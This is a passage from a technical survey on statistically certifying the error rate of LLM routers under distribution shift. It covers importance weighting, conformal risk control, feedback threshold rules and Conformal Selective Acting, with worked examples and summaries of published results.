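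Afrin and Shihab prove a similar result for judges. Without assumptions about how correctness depends on the inputs and scores, no method that uses only labels from the old domain and unlabelled data from the new one can guarantee accurate probabilities in the new domain. For example, two possible new domains might have identical questions and scores, but with every answer correct in one and only half correct in the other. A method without labels from either must output the same probabilities in both, so it must be wrong by at least 25 percentage points on average in one of them.

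Some concept shifts have other detectable effects. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) notes that a monitor without labels can sometimes detect more than covariate shift if extra assumptions hold. An update to the cheap model might also change the length of its answers, how often it refuses, or, in a cascade, the confidence. However, the failure rate can change without any of these changing.

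An audit would detect this update after about 515 labels, or about 69,000 incoming queries at a 1% audit rate. Rerunning a fixed set of queries with known answers is faster. If the set contains 500 easy queries that the router sends to the cheap model, an update like this would raise the number of failures from about 10 to about 35 in a single run. At Mixtral's price in Uddin and Bauer's study, each run would cost less than a dollar. The operator still needs the audit because a fixed set cannot detect a change in the incoming queries.

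### Monitoring without labels, or with extra assumptions

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) replace true outcomes with predictions from an error estimator, a second model trained to predict the main model's errors. They use labelled data to find a cut-off for predicted error above which most observations have large actual errors, then monitor the share of new observations above it. To limit false alarms, they assume that observations flagged despite having small errors do not become more common, on average, than in the original data.

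The estimator can be fairly inaccurate. On four datasets, including house prices and bicycle hire, it explained less than 30% of the variation in errors. After simulated shifts, it still flagged between 40% and 90% of the large errors, and usually fewer than a quarter of its flags were wrong.

This approach is harder to apply to a router. Amoukou and colleagues look for a cut-off at which at most 20% of flags are wrong, so at least 80% of the flagged queries must be failures. If the operator could recognise such queries from their text, the router should already be sending them to the strong model. In the easy/hard example, even the routed hard queries fail only 20% of the time, so if all of them were flagged, 80% of the flags would be wrong. After the shift, flagged queries that the cheap model answers correctly rise from 3.2% to 28.8% of routed traffic, which violates the assumption. An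 estimator that also uses the cheap model's answer could do better, but one that uses only the query would still fail to detect the model update described above.

WATCH, a monitor that Prinster and colleagues proposed in 2025, adds weights to a conformal test martingale. The weights adjust for changes in how common each kind of input is, so a mild covariate shift should not raise an alarm. A concept shift or a large number of unfamiliar inputs still can. WATCH needs labels to detect concept shift, and it needs accurate density ratios because errors in them can look like a real change.

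SHIFT-JEV uses unlabelled signals to choose between thresholds. Saeed and colleagues certify a separate threshold for each known kind of traffic and assign each new input to the nearest kind. Inputs that resemble no known kind, and all inputs after an alarm, get the strictest of the thresholds certified on the original data and on two sets of example shifts. This protects the operator only if new traffic is no harder for the model than the data used for certification. Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for unseen shifts.

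The study set a 10% limit on the error rate among answered inputs. The error rate exceeded this limit in 3 to 5 of 27 tests with the better risk scores, and in 5 to 15 with the model's highest option probability. Most of the improvement came from the risk score and the data used for certification, while choosing the threshold by distance made little difference.

### Responding to an alarm

An alarm about the queries alone is a good reason to collect more labels. If the operator responds to a fall in the routing rate by raising the audit rate from 1% to 20%, the 280 labels in the example take about 2,800 incoming queries to collect instead of 56,000. The e-process remains valid as long as the audit still picks queries at random and the operator does not use their outcomes to decide which ones to include.

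If the evidence about risk reaches 1/δ, the safest immediate response is to send all traffic to the strong model, which brings whole-traffic risk to zero. At Uddin and Bauer's prices and a routing rate of 50%, this roughly doubles the cost per query. Users may still see as many wrong answers if the strong model also does badly on the new queries, so the operator should check a sample of its answers too.

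While all traffic goes to the strong model, the operator can run the cheap model in the background on a random sample of current queries and label its answers, which users never see. The operator can then use the labels to check whether the failures are concentrated in one subject or began with a model update. If an update is responsible and the supplier still offers the old version, switching back may be enough to fix the problem.

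Otherwise, the operator needs a new threshold. In the example, a stricter threshold that sends only easy queries to the cheap model would have a routed risk of 2%. To confirm that the risk is below 5%, the operator can fix the threshold in advance and reverse the bet, multiplying the evidence by 1 + b(α − L) after each label. With δ = 0.05, the evidence reaches 1/δ = 20 after about 250 labels, provided that the traffic and models stay stable during collection.

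A cheaper option is to send only the affected queries to the strong model. If the operator used the existing labels to find these queries, they need new labels to confirm that the remaining queries are safe, because the old labels may make the affected queries look worse than they are and the remaining ones look better.

Once the cheap model is back in use, the operator restarts the monitor at 1. The operator can divide δ among the runs, as with repeated recalibrations. If there are up to four restarts in a year and the chance of any false alarm must be at most 5%, δ is 1% for each of the five runs. This raises the alarm level from 20 to 100 and the detection time in the example from 280 labels to about 430.

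## Reweighting the calibration data to match new queries

Recalibrating on new traffic can require a few hundred new labels. If the mix of queries has changed but the models have not, the operator may be able to reuse the old labels by giving more weight to calibration queries of kinds that have become more common and less weight to those of kinds that have become rarer. This requires only the old labels and unlabelled queries from the new traffic, which are already in the router's logs.

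### Importance weighting

Let p(x) be the share of query x in the old traffic and q(x) its share in the new traffic. Let r(x) be the chance that the router sends x to the cheap model and that model fails. The new whole-traffic risk is the sum of q(x)·r(x) over all possible queries. Multiplying and dividing by p(x) gives

Σ q(x)·r(x) = Σ p(x) · (q(x)/p(x)) · r(x)

The ratio q(x)/p(x) is the density ratio w(x), so the right-hand side is the weighted average E_old[w(x) · L] from earlier. Estimating this average from old data is called importance weighting.

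In the easy/hard example, the weights are 0.44 for easy queries and 6 for hard ones. Suppose the calibration set has 900 easy and 100 hard queries, and the cheap model fails on 14 easy and 6 hard queries that the router sends it. The unweighted risk is 2.0%. The weighted failures total 14 × 0.44 + 6 × 6, or about 42.2, so the weighted risk is 4.2%, close to the true risk of 4.24% on the new queries.

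The same weights give the new routing rate. The router sends 720 easy and 30 hard calibration queries to the cheap model, and their weights add up to 500 out of 1,000. Dividing 42.2 by 500 gives a routed risk of 8.4%, compared with a true value of 8.48%.

### The weighted calibration rule

Angelopoulos and colleagues build these weights into conformal risk control. For a new query x, the router uses the lowest threshold t that satisfies

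(w(x_1)·L_1(t) + … + w(x_n)·L_n(t) + w(x)) / (w(x_1) + … + w(x_n) + w(x)) ≤ α

Like the unweighted rule, the weighted rule treats the new query as a failure, but it gives that failure the query's own weight, so the threshold can differ from query to query. In the example, the left-hand side at the original threshold is 4.8% for a hard query and 4.3% for an easy one, so both meet a 5% limit. With a seventh hard failure in the calibration set, the figures would be 5.4% and 4.9%, and hard queries would need a stricter threshold than easy ones.

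Queries with a high weight also need more calibration data. At α = 5%, the calibration weights must add up to at least 19 times the new query's weight, even if the cheap model never fails. A hard query with a weight of 6 therefore needs a total calibration weight of at least 114. If no threshold satisfies the rule, the router sends the query to the strong model.

The proof changes one line of the earlier one. Take the n + 1 queries as a collection, with no record of which one is new. If query i is the new one, the probability of the collection is q(x_i) times p(x) for each of the others, which equals w(x_i) times the product of all the p(x). The chance that query i is the new one is therefore its share of the total weight, instead of 1/(n+1). The expected loss at t′ becomes

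(w(x_1)·L_1(t′) + … + w(x_{n+1})·L_{n+1}(t′)) / (w(x_1) + … + w(x_{n+1})) ≤ α

and the rest of the proof is the same. The guarantee is on expected whole-traffic risk, and it treats the weights as known.

If the weights never exceed a known bound B, the operator can instead apply the ordinary rule to the weighted losses and add B for the new query. This gives one threshold for all queries, but the operator must know the exact scale of the weights, while the first rule requires only their relative sizes.

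### When reweighting is valid

The derivation uses the same r(x) for old and new traffic, so it requires that the chance of failure on any given query has not changed. If a concept shift, such as a model update, changes that chance but not the queries, the weighted rule gives the same threshold as before.

The condition must also hold for whatever description of the query the weights use. Suppose the operator weights queries only by whether they are easy or hard, and the new hard queries are legal questions, on which the cheap model fails 40% of the time instead of 20%. The weighted estimate of whole-traffic risk is still 4.24%, but the true risk is 7.84%.

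The calibration set must also cover every kind of query in the new traffic. *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2026), which also assumes the weights are known, expresses this by requiring the weights to be finite and to average exactly 1 over the old traffic. If 5% of the new traffic is of a kind that never occurred before, the weights average only 0.95, and the old labels contain no information about that 5%.

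*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) studies feedback covariate shift, in which decision rules learned from past data affect the data collected later. This problem is related to the feedback loops mentioned earlier. The paper's weighting method works with or without feedback, but it still requires quantifying the shift.

### Estimating the weights

In practice, the operator has to estimate w(x). One way is to train a classifier to tell old queries from new ones. If the training data contain equal numbers of each and g(x) is the estimated probability that query x is new, then

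w(x) = g(x) / (1 − g(x))

With 1,000 old and 1,000 new queries in the example, 100 of the old and 600 of the new are hard. The classifier should therefore give a hard query a 6/7 probability of being new. Dividing this by the 1/7 probability that it is old gives a weight of 6. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that any classifier that outputs probabilities can be used to estimate the weights, but they leave the effect of errors in them to later work.

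Small errors in g(x) can cause large errors in the weight. Raising g(x) from 0.98 to 0.99 roughly doubles the weight, from 49 to 99. A classifier trained on 768-dimensional embeddings can also fit accidental differences between two samples of 1,000 queries, which would give some queries extreme weights.

Using fewer features makes the weights easier to estimate, but the failure rate among queries that share those features is then less likely to stay the same when the queries change. For example, the router's score is a single number, but legal and arithmetic questions that both score 0.8 may have different failure rates.

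Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization*, avoid estimating the likelihood ratio directly because this can be prohibitively hard for data such as images. Their method produces prediction sets, and they prove that coverage on the new data reaches the target up to a small, controllable error. They report that the method outperformed existing ones on several tasks, including question answering on MMLU.

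Errors in the weights also weaken the guarantee. Suppose the classifier gives hard queries a weight of 4 instead of 6, and easy ones 0.67 instead of 0.44. These would be the right weights for traffic with 40% hard queries, so the guarantee holds for that mix. The real traffic has 60% hard queries, which is 20 points away in total variation distance, so the expected risk can be as high as α + 20 points. In general, if the weights average 1 and the operator estimates them on data kept apart from the calibration set,

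expected risk ≤ α + ½ · E_old|ŵ(x) − w(x)|

where ŵ is the estimated weight. Here the actual harm is smaller than the bound allows, but it still matters. The wrong weights predict a routed risk of 5.6% at the original threshold, when the true figure is 8.48%.

The operator can catch this error without new labels, because the wrong weights predict a routing rate of 60% and the logged rate is 50%. Even if the two rates matched, the weights could still be wrong, because errors on different kinds of query can cancel out.

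### How much the old labels are worth

Weighting makes the estimate noisier because a few queries count for much more than the rest. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

(w_1 + … + w_n)² / (w_1² + … + w_n²)

The effective sample size for the 1,000 calibration queries in the example is 1,000² / 3,778, or about 265. For the 750 routed queries, it is about 205. Only 30 of the routed queries are hard, but they carry 36% of the weight.

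Even 205 overstates the precision here, because most of the weighted failures come from those 30 hard queries. The weighted routed risk has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for the unweighted one. About 100 labelled queries from the new routed traffic would give the same precision without any assumption about the weights or old failure rates. Reweighting is therefore most useful when new labels are very expensive or slow to arrive.

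An operator who expects more hard queries can prepare by labelling more of them in advance. With 500 easy and 500 hard queries in the calibration set, the weights for the same new traffic would be 0.8 and 1.2, and the effective sample size would be about 962.

The effective sample size of the whole calibration set can also understate the evidence about routed queries. Suppose the operator adopts a stricter threshold that sends only easy queries to the cheap model. All 720 routed calibration queries then have the same weight, so the effective sample size for routed risk is 720. About 14 of them are failures, and this 2% failure rate easily passes a 5% limit. The old labels are enough to show that the stricter threshold is safe, even though they are a poor basis for judging the original one.

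Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in 640 simulated cases. The number of labels needed to certify a threshold had a rank correlation of 0.94 with a measure based on the weights of accepted queries, and only 0.03 with the effective sample size of the whole set. In a second family of simulations, where many cases reached the cap on sample size, the first correlation was only 0.50.

### Limits that hold with high probability

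To limit routed risk, an operator can use a weighted version of the linear constraint that Wang and colleagues used for LEC. Let S be 1 if the router sends the query to the cheap model and 0 otherwise. Routed risk on the new traffic is at most α exactly when

E_old[w(x) · (L − αS)] ≤ 0

In the example, this average is +0.0174 at the original threshold and −0.0096 if only easy queries go to the cheap model. Each hard query sent to the cheap model adds 5.7 to the total if it fails and subtracts 0.3 if it succeeds, so a few failures on hard queries can determine the result.

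The binomial test no longer applies directly because the terms differ in size. One solution is to keep each routed calibration query with probability w(x) divided by the largest weight among these queries, and discard the rest. If the weights are exact, the remaining queries are a random sample from the new routed traffic, so the binomial test is valid again. At the original threshold, this keeps all 30 hard queries but only about 53 of the 720 easy ones. Other tests use all the data but need a larger allowance for sampling error when the weights vary a lot.

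*High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift* (Almeida, Bravo and colleagues, 2025) addresses the assumption in Learn then Test that calibration and later data share one distribution. According to Liu and colleagues, one of their theorems covers risk among any chosen subset of cases, which includes routed risk. The theorem allows estimated weights but assumes they have a certain accuracy.

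Two other studies concern prediction sets. Pournaderi and Xiang (2024), in *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, bound how far coverage can fall below its target for a particular calibration set, whereas earlier results bounded only average coverage across calibration sets. Zecchin, Hellström and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization and Informativeness of Weighted Conformal Risk Control Under Covariate Shift*, study how informative the sets remain. A router's equivalent of an uninformative set is a threshold that sends almost every query to the strong model. Their analysis covers risk over all traffic, not routed risk.

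Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, consider an operator who keeps adding labels and recalibrating. They guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the risk is at most α after every recalibration, so the operator does not have to divide δ among the recalibrations. They subtract a correction from α and choose the lowest threshold whose weighted risk is at most the result.

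The correction is much larger when the queries shift. With 1,000 calibration queries, α = 5% and δ = 10%, it is at least about 1.7 percentage points if nothing has changed. With the weights from the easy/hard example, it is at least about 14.8 points, which exceeds α, so no threshold can pass. Passing would require at least about 8,800 calibration queries, even if the cheap model never failed. This is partly because the correction depends on the squared weights of all calibration queries, including those that the router never sends to the cheap model. Hultberg and colleagues take the weights as known and leave errors in them as an open problem.

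### Losses that can rise and fall

All the weighted versions of conformal risk control so far need a monotone loss, which rules out counting every wrong final answer. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, allow such losses if the operator chooses from a fixed list of m thresholds. The expected risk can then exceed α, but by no more than an amount that shrinks as the calibration set grows. For a loss between 0 and 1 and independent data, the excess without a shift is at most

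√(ln(2m) / (2n)) + 1 / (2·√(2n·ln(2m)))

With 100 thresholds and 10,000 calibration queries, this bound is 1.8 percentage points. Under a shift with weights of at most 6, the main part of the bound is six times as large, or 10.7 points. Reducing it to one point would take about 1.1 million calibration queries.

The theorem for shifted data also requires the risk at the strictest setting to be below the limit α by some margin on the new traffic. If the loss counts every wrong answer, the strong model's own error rate on that traffic must therefore be below α. Aldirawi and colleagues assume that the weights are known and bounded. They note that cutting off large weights reduces noise but biases the risk estimate.

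### Routed risk in batches

Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, limit both kinds of risk with a method called SCoRE. For each new query, they compute an e-value, a non-negative number E that satisfies

E[ℓ·E] ≤ 1

where ℓ is the loss if the cheap model answers that query. To limit whole-traffic risk, the router uses the cheap model when the e-value is at least 1/α. For every query that it routes, α times the e-value is then at least 1, so the expected loss from routed queries is at most α times the expected value of ℓ·E, which is at most α.

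For routed risk, SCoRE processes a batch of m queries together. It finds the largest k for which the k highest e-values are all at least m/(αk), and the router can send those k queries to the cheap model. With 100 queries and α = 5%, it can route 40 if each has an e-value of at least 50. The average loss among the routed queries is then at most α/m times the sum of ℓ·E over the batch, and the expected value of this bound is at most α.

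This is consistent with the earlier finding that no rule can guarantee the error rate given acceptance for every distribution. SCoRE assigns zero risk to a batch with no routed queries, so these batches can offset batches whose risk is too high. For example, if the score is useless and the cheap model fails on 6% of queries, a system could route every query to that model in five batches out of six, route none in the sixth, and still meet a 5% limit.

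The batch must also contain more than one query. If the router decides on each query as it arrives, the batch size is 1 and the limit on routed risk becomes a limit on whole-traffic risk. SCoRE is therefore better suited to jobs such as sorting a day's documents overnight than to a live chat service.

Bai and Jin extend both guarantees to covariate shift by weighting the e-values. Liu and colleagues report that this extension includes an analysis of errors in the weights, though it does not show how many queries an operator needs.

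| Method | Risk it limits on new traffic | Form of the guarantee | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted rule of Angelopoulos and colleagues | Whole-traffic risk | Expected risk | Known |
| Almeida and colleagues | Includes routed risk | High probability | Estimates allowed, with an assumed accuracy |
| Hultberg and colleagues | Whole-traffic risk | High probability, at every recalibration | Known |
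| Aldirawi and colleagues | Risk over all traffic, including non-monotone losses | Expected risk, with an added term | Known and bounded |
| SCoRE, by Bai and Jin | Whole-traffic risk, or routed risk in a batch | Expected risk | Includes an analysis of estimated weights |

### Certifying risk and savings together

A router can meet any of these limits by sending almost nothing to the cheap model, so an operator who has promised a certain saving also needs a guarantee that the routing rate on the new traffic is at least β. Liu and colleagues either certify a threshold for both guarantees together or certify none.

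Their practical method requires the operator to fix a list of thresholds and a set of K groups before seeing the data, and assumes that all queries in a group have the same weight. It then works in four steps:

1. Split the labelled old queries into two parts, and do the same with the unlabelled new ones. Use one part of each to estimate every group's weight, which is its share of the new traffic divided by its share of the old.
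2. For each threshold, use the other old queries to compute an upper confidence bound on the average of w(x)·(L − αS). The threshold passes only if this bound is below zero by at least an allowance for errors in the weights.
3. Use the other new queries to compute a lower confidence bound on the routing rate. The threshold passes only if this bound is at least β. This step needs neither labels nor weights.
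4. Among the thresholds that pass both tests, choose the one with the highest lower bound on the routing rate. If there are none, refuse.

The groups must also be fine enough that each threshold accepts or rejects all the queries in a group. An operator who divides queries into easy and hard therefore also has to divide each of those groups by router score.

The amount of data depends on how close β is to the highest routing rate that the risk limit allows. Let s be the gap between the two, and let κ be the amount by which the failure rate exceeds α for the last queries the router could add before reaching the limit. If the weights are known exactly, the method needs, apart from constants and logarithms, about

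β/(κs)² labelled old queries and β/s² unlabelled new ones

After the shift in the easy/hard example, the router can send all the routed easy queries, 32% of traffic, to the cheap model and then add hard ones until routed risk reaches 5%, at a routing rate of 38.4%. Hard queries fail 20% of the time, so κ is 15 points. Requiring a routing rate of at least 34% then takes about 7,800 labelled and 180 unlabelled queries, ignoring constant factors. Raising the minimum to 36.2% halves the gap to 38.4% and roughly quadruples both numbers. In one family of simulations, the number of labels scaled as the gap to the power −2.002, very close to the −2 that the theory predicts.

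For risk limits between 20% and 90%, Liu and colleagues also prove that no valid method given only a bound on the weights can succeed in every case with substantially less data. At some settings, as described earlier, no amount of data is enough for such a method. Almost every query is unique, so an operator with old labels and new queries rarely sees the same query in both and has to assume that similar queries have similar weights.

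This result also applies to weights from a classifier. These weights are useful only because the classifier's design assumes some pattern in how the traffic changed, and the data can't fully confirm that assumption. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (Adil and Blasiok, 2026) notes that few theoretical guarantees exist for algorithms in this area, and studies the simpler problem of estimating an average over the new data.

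The practical method makes its assumption explicit through the groups, but it still fails under the shifts within groups described earlier.

Liu and colleagues ran each method at least 1,000 times in the 1,024 simulated settings mentioned earlier, with δ at 5%. A violation is a run in which a method certified a threshold that broke either requirement.

| Method | Settings where it certified a threshold | Settings with significantly too many violations |
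|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | 583 | 0 |
| Weights estimated by group | 8 | 0 |
| Weighted conformal calibration | 40 | 40 |
| Risk test without a minimum routing rate | 112 | 108 |
| Estimates used with no allowance for error | 1,024 | 662 |

The first two methods had no violations. Weighted conformal calibration did badly because it does not guarantee this pair of requirements, so its result does not contradict the theorem of Angelopoulos and colleagues.

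The method with estimated weights needed far more samples than the one with exact weights. In one setting, the method with exact weights began to certify thresholds with 4,096 samples and did so in every run with 16,384. The method with estimated weights needed 524,288 samples to begin certifying thresholds and 1,048,576 to do so in every run. The two methods also differ in other details, so estimating the weights may not explain the whole gap. Replacing the risk test with one inspired by SCoRE helped slightly in eight settings and made no difference in the others.

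In the earlier test on real questions, from SQuAD to NewsQA, every refusal was due to risk, not the routing rate. Even at a 20% error limit, double the limit in the test, the better model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, could have answered only about 53% of questions, below the required 60%. The method also refused in all 11 variants with different numbers of groups and bounds on the weights.

A method that never certified a threshold would have had the same record on these questions. The only evidence that this method can certify a safe threshold comes from simulations. With four groups, 262,144 labelled queries and 262,144 unlabelled queries, it certified a threshold in every run when the highest safe routing rate was 20 points above the minimum. With a gap of 12 points, it needed about a million of each. None of the 16,297 certificates it issued in that experiment was wrong.

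## Adjusting the threshold during deployment

An operator who keeps labelling outcomes after launch can use the new labels to adjust the threshold. Unlike reweighting, this can also correct for a concept shift, because the new labels reflect how the models behave now. Depending on the method, the resulting limit applies to a long-run average, to the error rate at every moment, or only to traffic that has already arrived.

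### A feedback rule for the threshold

Gibbs and Candès introduced adaptive conformal inference in 2021 for prediction sets on data that change over time. The same idea gives a simple rule for a router. Let t_k be the threshold for query k, and let L_k be 1 if the router sent that query to the cheap model and the model failed, and 0 otherwise. After each outcome, the operator sets

t_{k+1} = t_k + γ(L_k − α)

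where γ is the step size. With α = 5% and γ = 0.01, a failure raises the threshold by 0.0095 and any other outcome lowers it by 0.0005. One failure therefore cancels 19 other outcomes, and the threshold stays level only when 5% of all queries go to the cheap model and fail there. The rule needs no calibration set, although a calibrated threshold is a sensible starting point.

To see what this achieves, add up the updates for queries 1 to T. The thresholds in between cancel, which leaves

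t_{T+1} − t_1 = γ · (L_1 + … + L_T − αT)

Dividing by γT gives the telescoping identity:

average loss = α + (t_{T+1} − t_1) / (γT)

This is pure arithmetic, so it holds for any sequence of queries, including ones a user picks to mislead the router. It also holds if a supplier replaces the cheap model halfway through.

The identity limits risk only because the threshold cannot rise far. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so once the threshold is above 1, the router sends nothing to the cheap model, the losses are zero and the threshold falls again. It therefore never exceeds 1 + γ. In the worst case it starts at 0, and the average loss is then at most α + (1 + γ)/(γT). (With the reversed sign in Kotte's published update, similar algebra holds, but the threshold can fall without limit, so the identity bounds nothing.)

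| Labelled queries | Largest excess over α, γ = 0.01 | Largest excess over α, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50.5 points | 5.5 points |
| 1,000 | 10.1 points | 1.1 points |
| 10,000 | 1.0 point | 0.1 points |

After 200 queries, the smaller step size guarantees almost nothing. Starting from a calibrated threshold of 0.6 instead of 0 helps, but the excess could still be 20.5 points.

A larger step size gives a tighter bound and a faster response. If a shift raises whole-traffic risk to 8%, the threshold at first rises by an average of 0.0003 per labelled query with γ = 0.01. Raising it by 0.1 therefore takes about 330 labelled queries, compared with about 33 when γ = 0.1. But with γ = 0.1, a single failure raises the threshold by 0.095, so the routing rate swings widely even without a shift.

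The threshold can also fall too far when failures are rare. If the cheap model fails on only 2% of queries even when it receives all of them, the threshold keeps falling below 0, where it no longer affects routing. After 10,000 such queries it would be about 3 below zero, and it would take more than 300 failures in a row to bring it back to 0. The operator can prevent this by resetting the threshold to 0 whenever it falls lower. Each reset only makes the threshold stricter than the formula requires, so the upper limit on average loss still holds. With these resets, the limit applies to any T consecutive labelled queries.

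The same derivation works for any loss between 0 and 1, monotone or not, such as a graded measure of severity. But the loss must be at most α whenever the router sends everything to the strong model. A loss that counts every wrong final answer breaks this condition if the strong model is wrong on more than a fraction α of queries. The threshold would then keep rising while the average loss stayed above α.

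### What a long-run average allows

Suppose an operator labels 100 queries a day with γ = 0.01 and α = 5%, and the threshold starts at 0. On the first day, the cheap model receives every query and fails on all of them, which raises the threshold to 0.95. No failures occur over the next 19 days, and the threshold falls back to 0. This cycle could repeat forever with an average loss of exactly 5%.

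Some operators cannot accept such days. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) describes a hospital that runs its own model to answer clinical questions. The hospital's contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail an automatic check. This limit applies continuously, so a later month with few failures would not undo a breach caused by an early cluster of them.

That contract also limits errors among released answers, which correspond to routed risk. The feedback rule counts every query sent to the strong model as zero loss, so it controls only whole-traffic risk. If all traffic became hard and the cheap model failed on 20% of the queries it received, the rule would settle at sending it about 25% of traffic. Whole-traffic risk would then be 5%, while routed risk would be 20%.

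Khosravi and Huo measured a similar gap with A-RCPS, an earlier method that limits risk over all queries. With a 10% limit on simulated data, errors came to 4.2% of all queries but 14.7% of released answers. On MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams, the figures were 12.8% and 20.6%.

An operator could try to control routed risk by updating the threshold only after queries that went to the cheap model. The identity then holds with T replaced by the number of routed queries. But once the threshold passes the highest score, the router sends no more queries to the cheap model, so the threshold stops updating. The operator then has to lower it by hand, and each time the router can again make up to about 100 failures more than the limit allows.

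### Late and missing labels

Late labels weaken the limit. Suppose each label arrives 500 queries after the router's decision. When the threshold passes 1, up to 500 earlier queries still have no labels, and every failure among them came from a threshold that was too low. With γ = 0.01, the average loss over T queries can exceed α by up to (100 + 501)/T. After 10,000 queries, the excess can be up to 6.0 points, compared with 1.0 point when labels arrive immediately.

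If the operator audits a random 1% of incoming queries, the identity applies only to the audited queries. Collecting 10,000 of them takes a million incoming queries. The average over all traffic also differs from the audited average by sampling error, with a standard error of about 0.2 points here.

The operator must skip the update for queries outside the audit. If the rule counted them as successes, it would record only about one of every 100 failures. The recorded losses would then average at most about 1%, however badly the cheap model did, and the threshold would fall until every query went to the cheap model.

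For routed risk, missing labels are a more basic problem. Kotte considers systems that receive labels only for the outputs they release. If the data can change arbitrarily, no such system can guarantee, even with probability 1 − δ, that the error rate among released outputs stays within a limit at every moment, unless it releases nothing. A router has the same problem with queries it sends to the strong model, because it receives no label showing whether the cheap model would have handled them.

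Running the cheap model in the background on those queries and grading its answers supplies the missing labels. At the prices in Uddin and Bauer's study, the extra runs add only about 4% to the cost of each query that GPT-4 answers, not counting grading. Even complete labels describe only past queries, so a limit on future routed risk also needs an assumption about how that risk can change.

### Conformal Selective Acting

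Khosravi and Huo propose Conformal Selective Acting (CSA), a method meant to limit routed risk at every moment. They designed it for a single model that either releases an answer or abstains, with an automatic verifier that checks every answer. In a router, the strong model would take the queries on which the system abstains.

The operator fixes a list of thresholds, 15 in the main tests, and runs a separate e-process for each. Each uses the reversed bet described earlier, in which successes raise the evidence that a threshold is safe and failures lower it. Only queries that score at least t count towards the evidence for threshold t. Each threshold gets a share of δ, so with 15 thresholds and δ = 10%, the published algorithm certifies a threshold when its evidence reaches 300. The system always uses the loosest certified threshold and releases nothing until it has certified one.

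The system can gather evidence for a looser threshold only if the verifier also checks withheld answers. Without those checks, the system stays at its current threshold. Late labels delay certification but do not make the current threshold less safe, whereas under the feedback rule, late labels allow more failures.

With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the error rate among all answers released so far never exceeds α plus a margin that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of released answers. The margin is unavoidable because the error rate is 100% if the first released answer is wrong. The method therefore cannot guarantee strict compliance with the hospital's contract.

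The proof does not need exchangeable queries, and it allows the model to change between queries. It needs the following conditions:

- The operator fixes the model and the score for each query before seeing its outcome.
- At any given time, the error rate among accepted answers never falls as the threshold loosens.
- A threshold that has become safe does not become unsafe later. A more general version allows a limited rise in risk and adds it to the bound.

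Certification can be slow when α is small. The fastest bet divides the gap between α and the failure rate by α(1 − α), but the published bet divides it by (1 − α)². When α is 5%, the published bet is 19 times smaller. If the true failure rate at a threshold is 2%, certifying that threshold takes about 5,800 queries that score above it with the published bet, compared with about 470 with the fastest bet. Even with no failures, the published bet takes about 2,060.

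### Tests of Conformal Selective Acting

In tests without a deliberate shift, CSA released answers to 71.7% of GSM8K questions with a 2.6% error rate, against a limit of 5%. Learn then Test released only 9.0%. On MedQA, with a 20% limit, CSA released 39.4% and Learn then Test released 24.3%. Some of this advantage probably comes from CSA having more labels. It received a verifier result for every question in a stream that repeated the test set 30 times, while Learn then Test used only its calibration data.

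To test shifts, Khosravi and Huo sorted the same questions by confidence score and rearranged them, for example by putting easy questions before hard ones. They used four orders of MedQA, one of them random, with error limits of 5%, 10% and 20%, and four orders of GSM8K with a limit of 5%. They ran each of these 16 settings 10 times and counted a run as a violation if the running error rate among released answers exceeded the limit.

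| Method | Runs with a violation, of 160 | Settings where it released nothing, of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| CSA | 0 | 9 |
| Conformal risk control | 36 | 9 |
| Learn then Test | 40 | 10 |
| Weighted conformal prediction (Barber and colleagues) | 99 | 0 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 135 | 0 |
| Releasing every answer | 160 | 0 |

Learn then Test exceeded the 20% limit in all ten runs of each rearranged MedQA order. Conformal risk control exceeded its 5% limit in all ten runs of two GSM8K orders, with average error rates of 5.4% and 14.6%. The many violations for adaptive conformal inference are unsurprising, because the method does not control the error rate among released answers at every moment, which is what this test measured.

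CSA had no violations, but it released nothing in more than half of the settings. According to the paper's abstract, however, in every setting CSA met the limit without refusing. The model's accuracy may explain most of the refusals. CSA also released nothing on MedQA at the 5% and 10% limits in the tests without a shift, and those two limits account for eight of the 16 settings here.

These tests also leave the most important assumption largely untested. Rearranging the questions by score kept the chance of an error at any given score the same, so a shift towards hard questions mainly meant that fewer answers passed the threshold. A more demanding test would use questions that the model answers confidently but incorrectly.

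Another experiment came closer to this by fine-tuning the model between batches of questions. It covered five model-benchmark pairs, with 10,300 original answers that the experimenters reshuffled into longer streams. CSA had no recorded violations in 100 runs and released at least half of the answers in each main setting. On mathematics, the loosest safe threshold became stricter after three of the seven updates, so the method tolerated some departures from its assumption.

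However, the count of violations for that part was lenient. It excluded the first 500 released answers and included later error rates only if they exceeded the limit plus the margin. In at least one run with a limit of 40%, the running error rate reached 57.7% after those 500 answers without counting as a violation.

Khosravi and Huo also tried CSA with only a random share of questions labelled. Each label is then weighted by the inverse of the audit rate, and the bets have to be smaller. On a set of mathematics problems with a 40% limit, the first certification came after about 70 questions with full labelling and about 705 with 10% of questions labelled. The running error rate crossed the limit in 1 of 20 runs with full labelling and in 6 of 20 at the 10% rate. In theory, certification at a 1% audit rate could take up to 100 times as long as with full labelling.

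### When risk rises after certification

The basic version of CSA never withdraws a certificate, even if the risk at a certified threshold later rises above α and the evidence for that threshold starts to fall as a result. The system can move only to looser thresholds.

In the easy/hard example, CSA could certify the original threshold when routed risk was 2.72%. After the shift to 60% hard queries, the router would keep using that threshold, and routed risk would rise to 8.48%. The average error rate since launch, like the running risk described earlier, would rise slowly.

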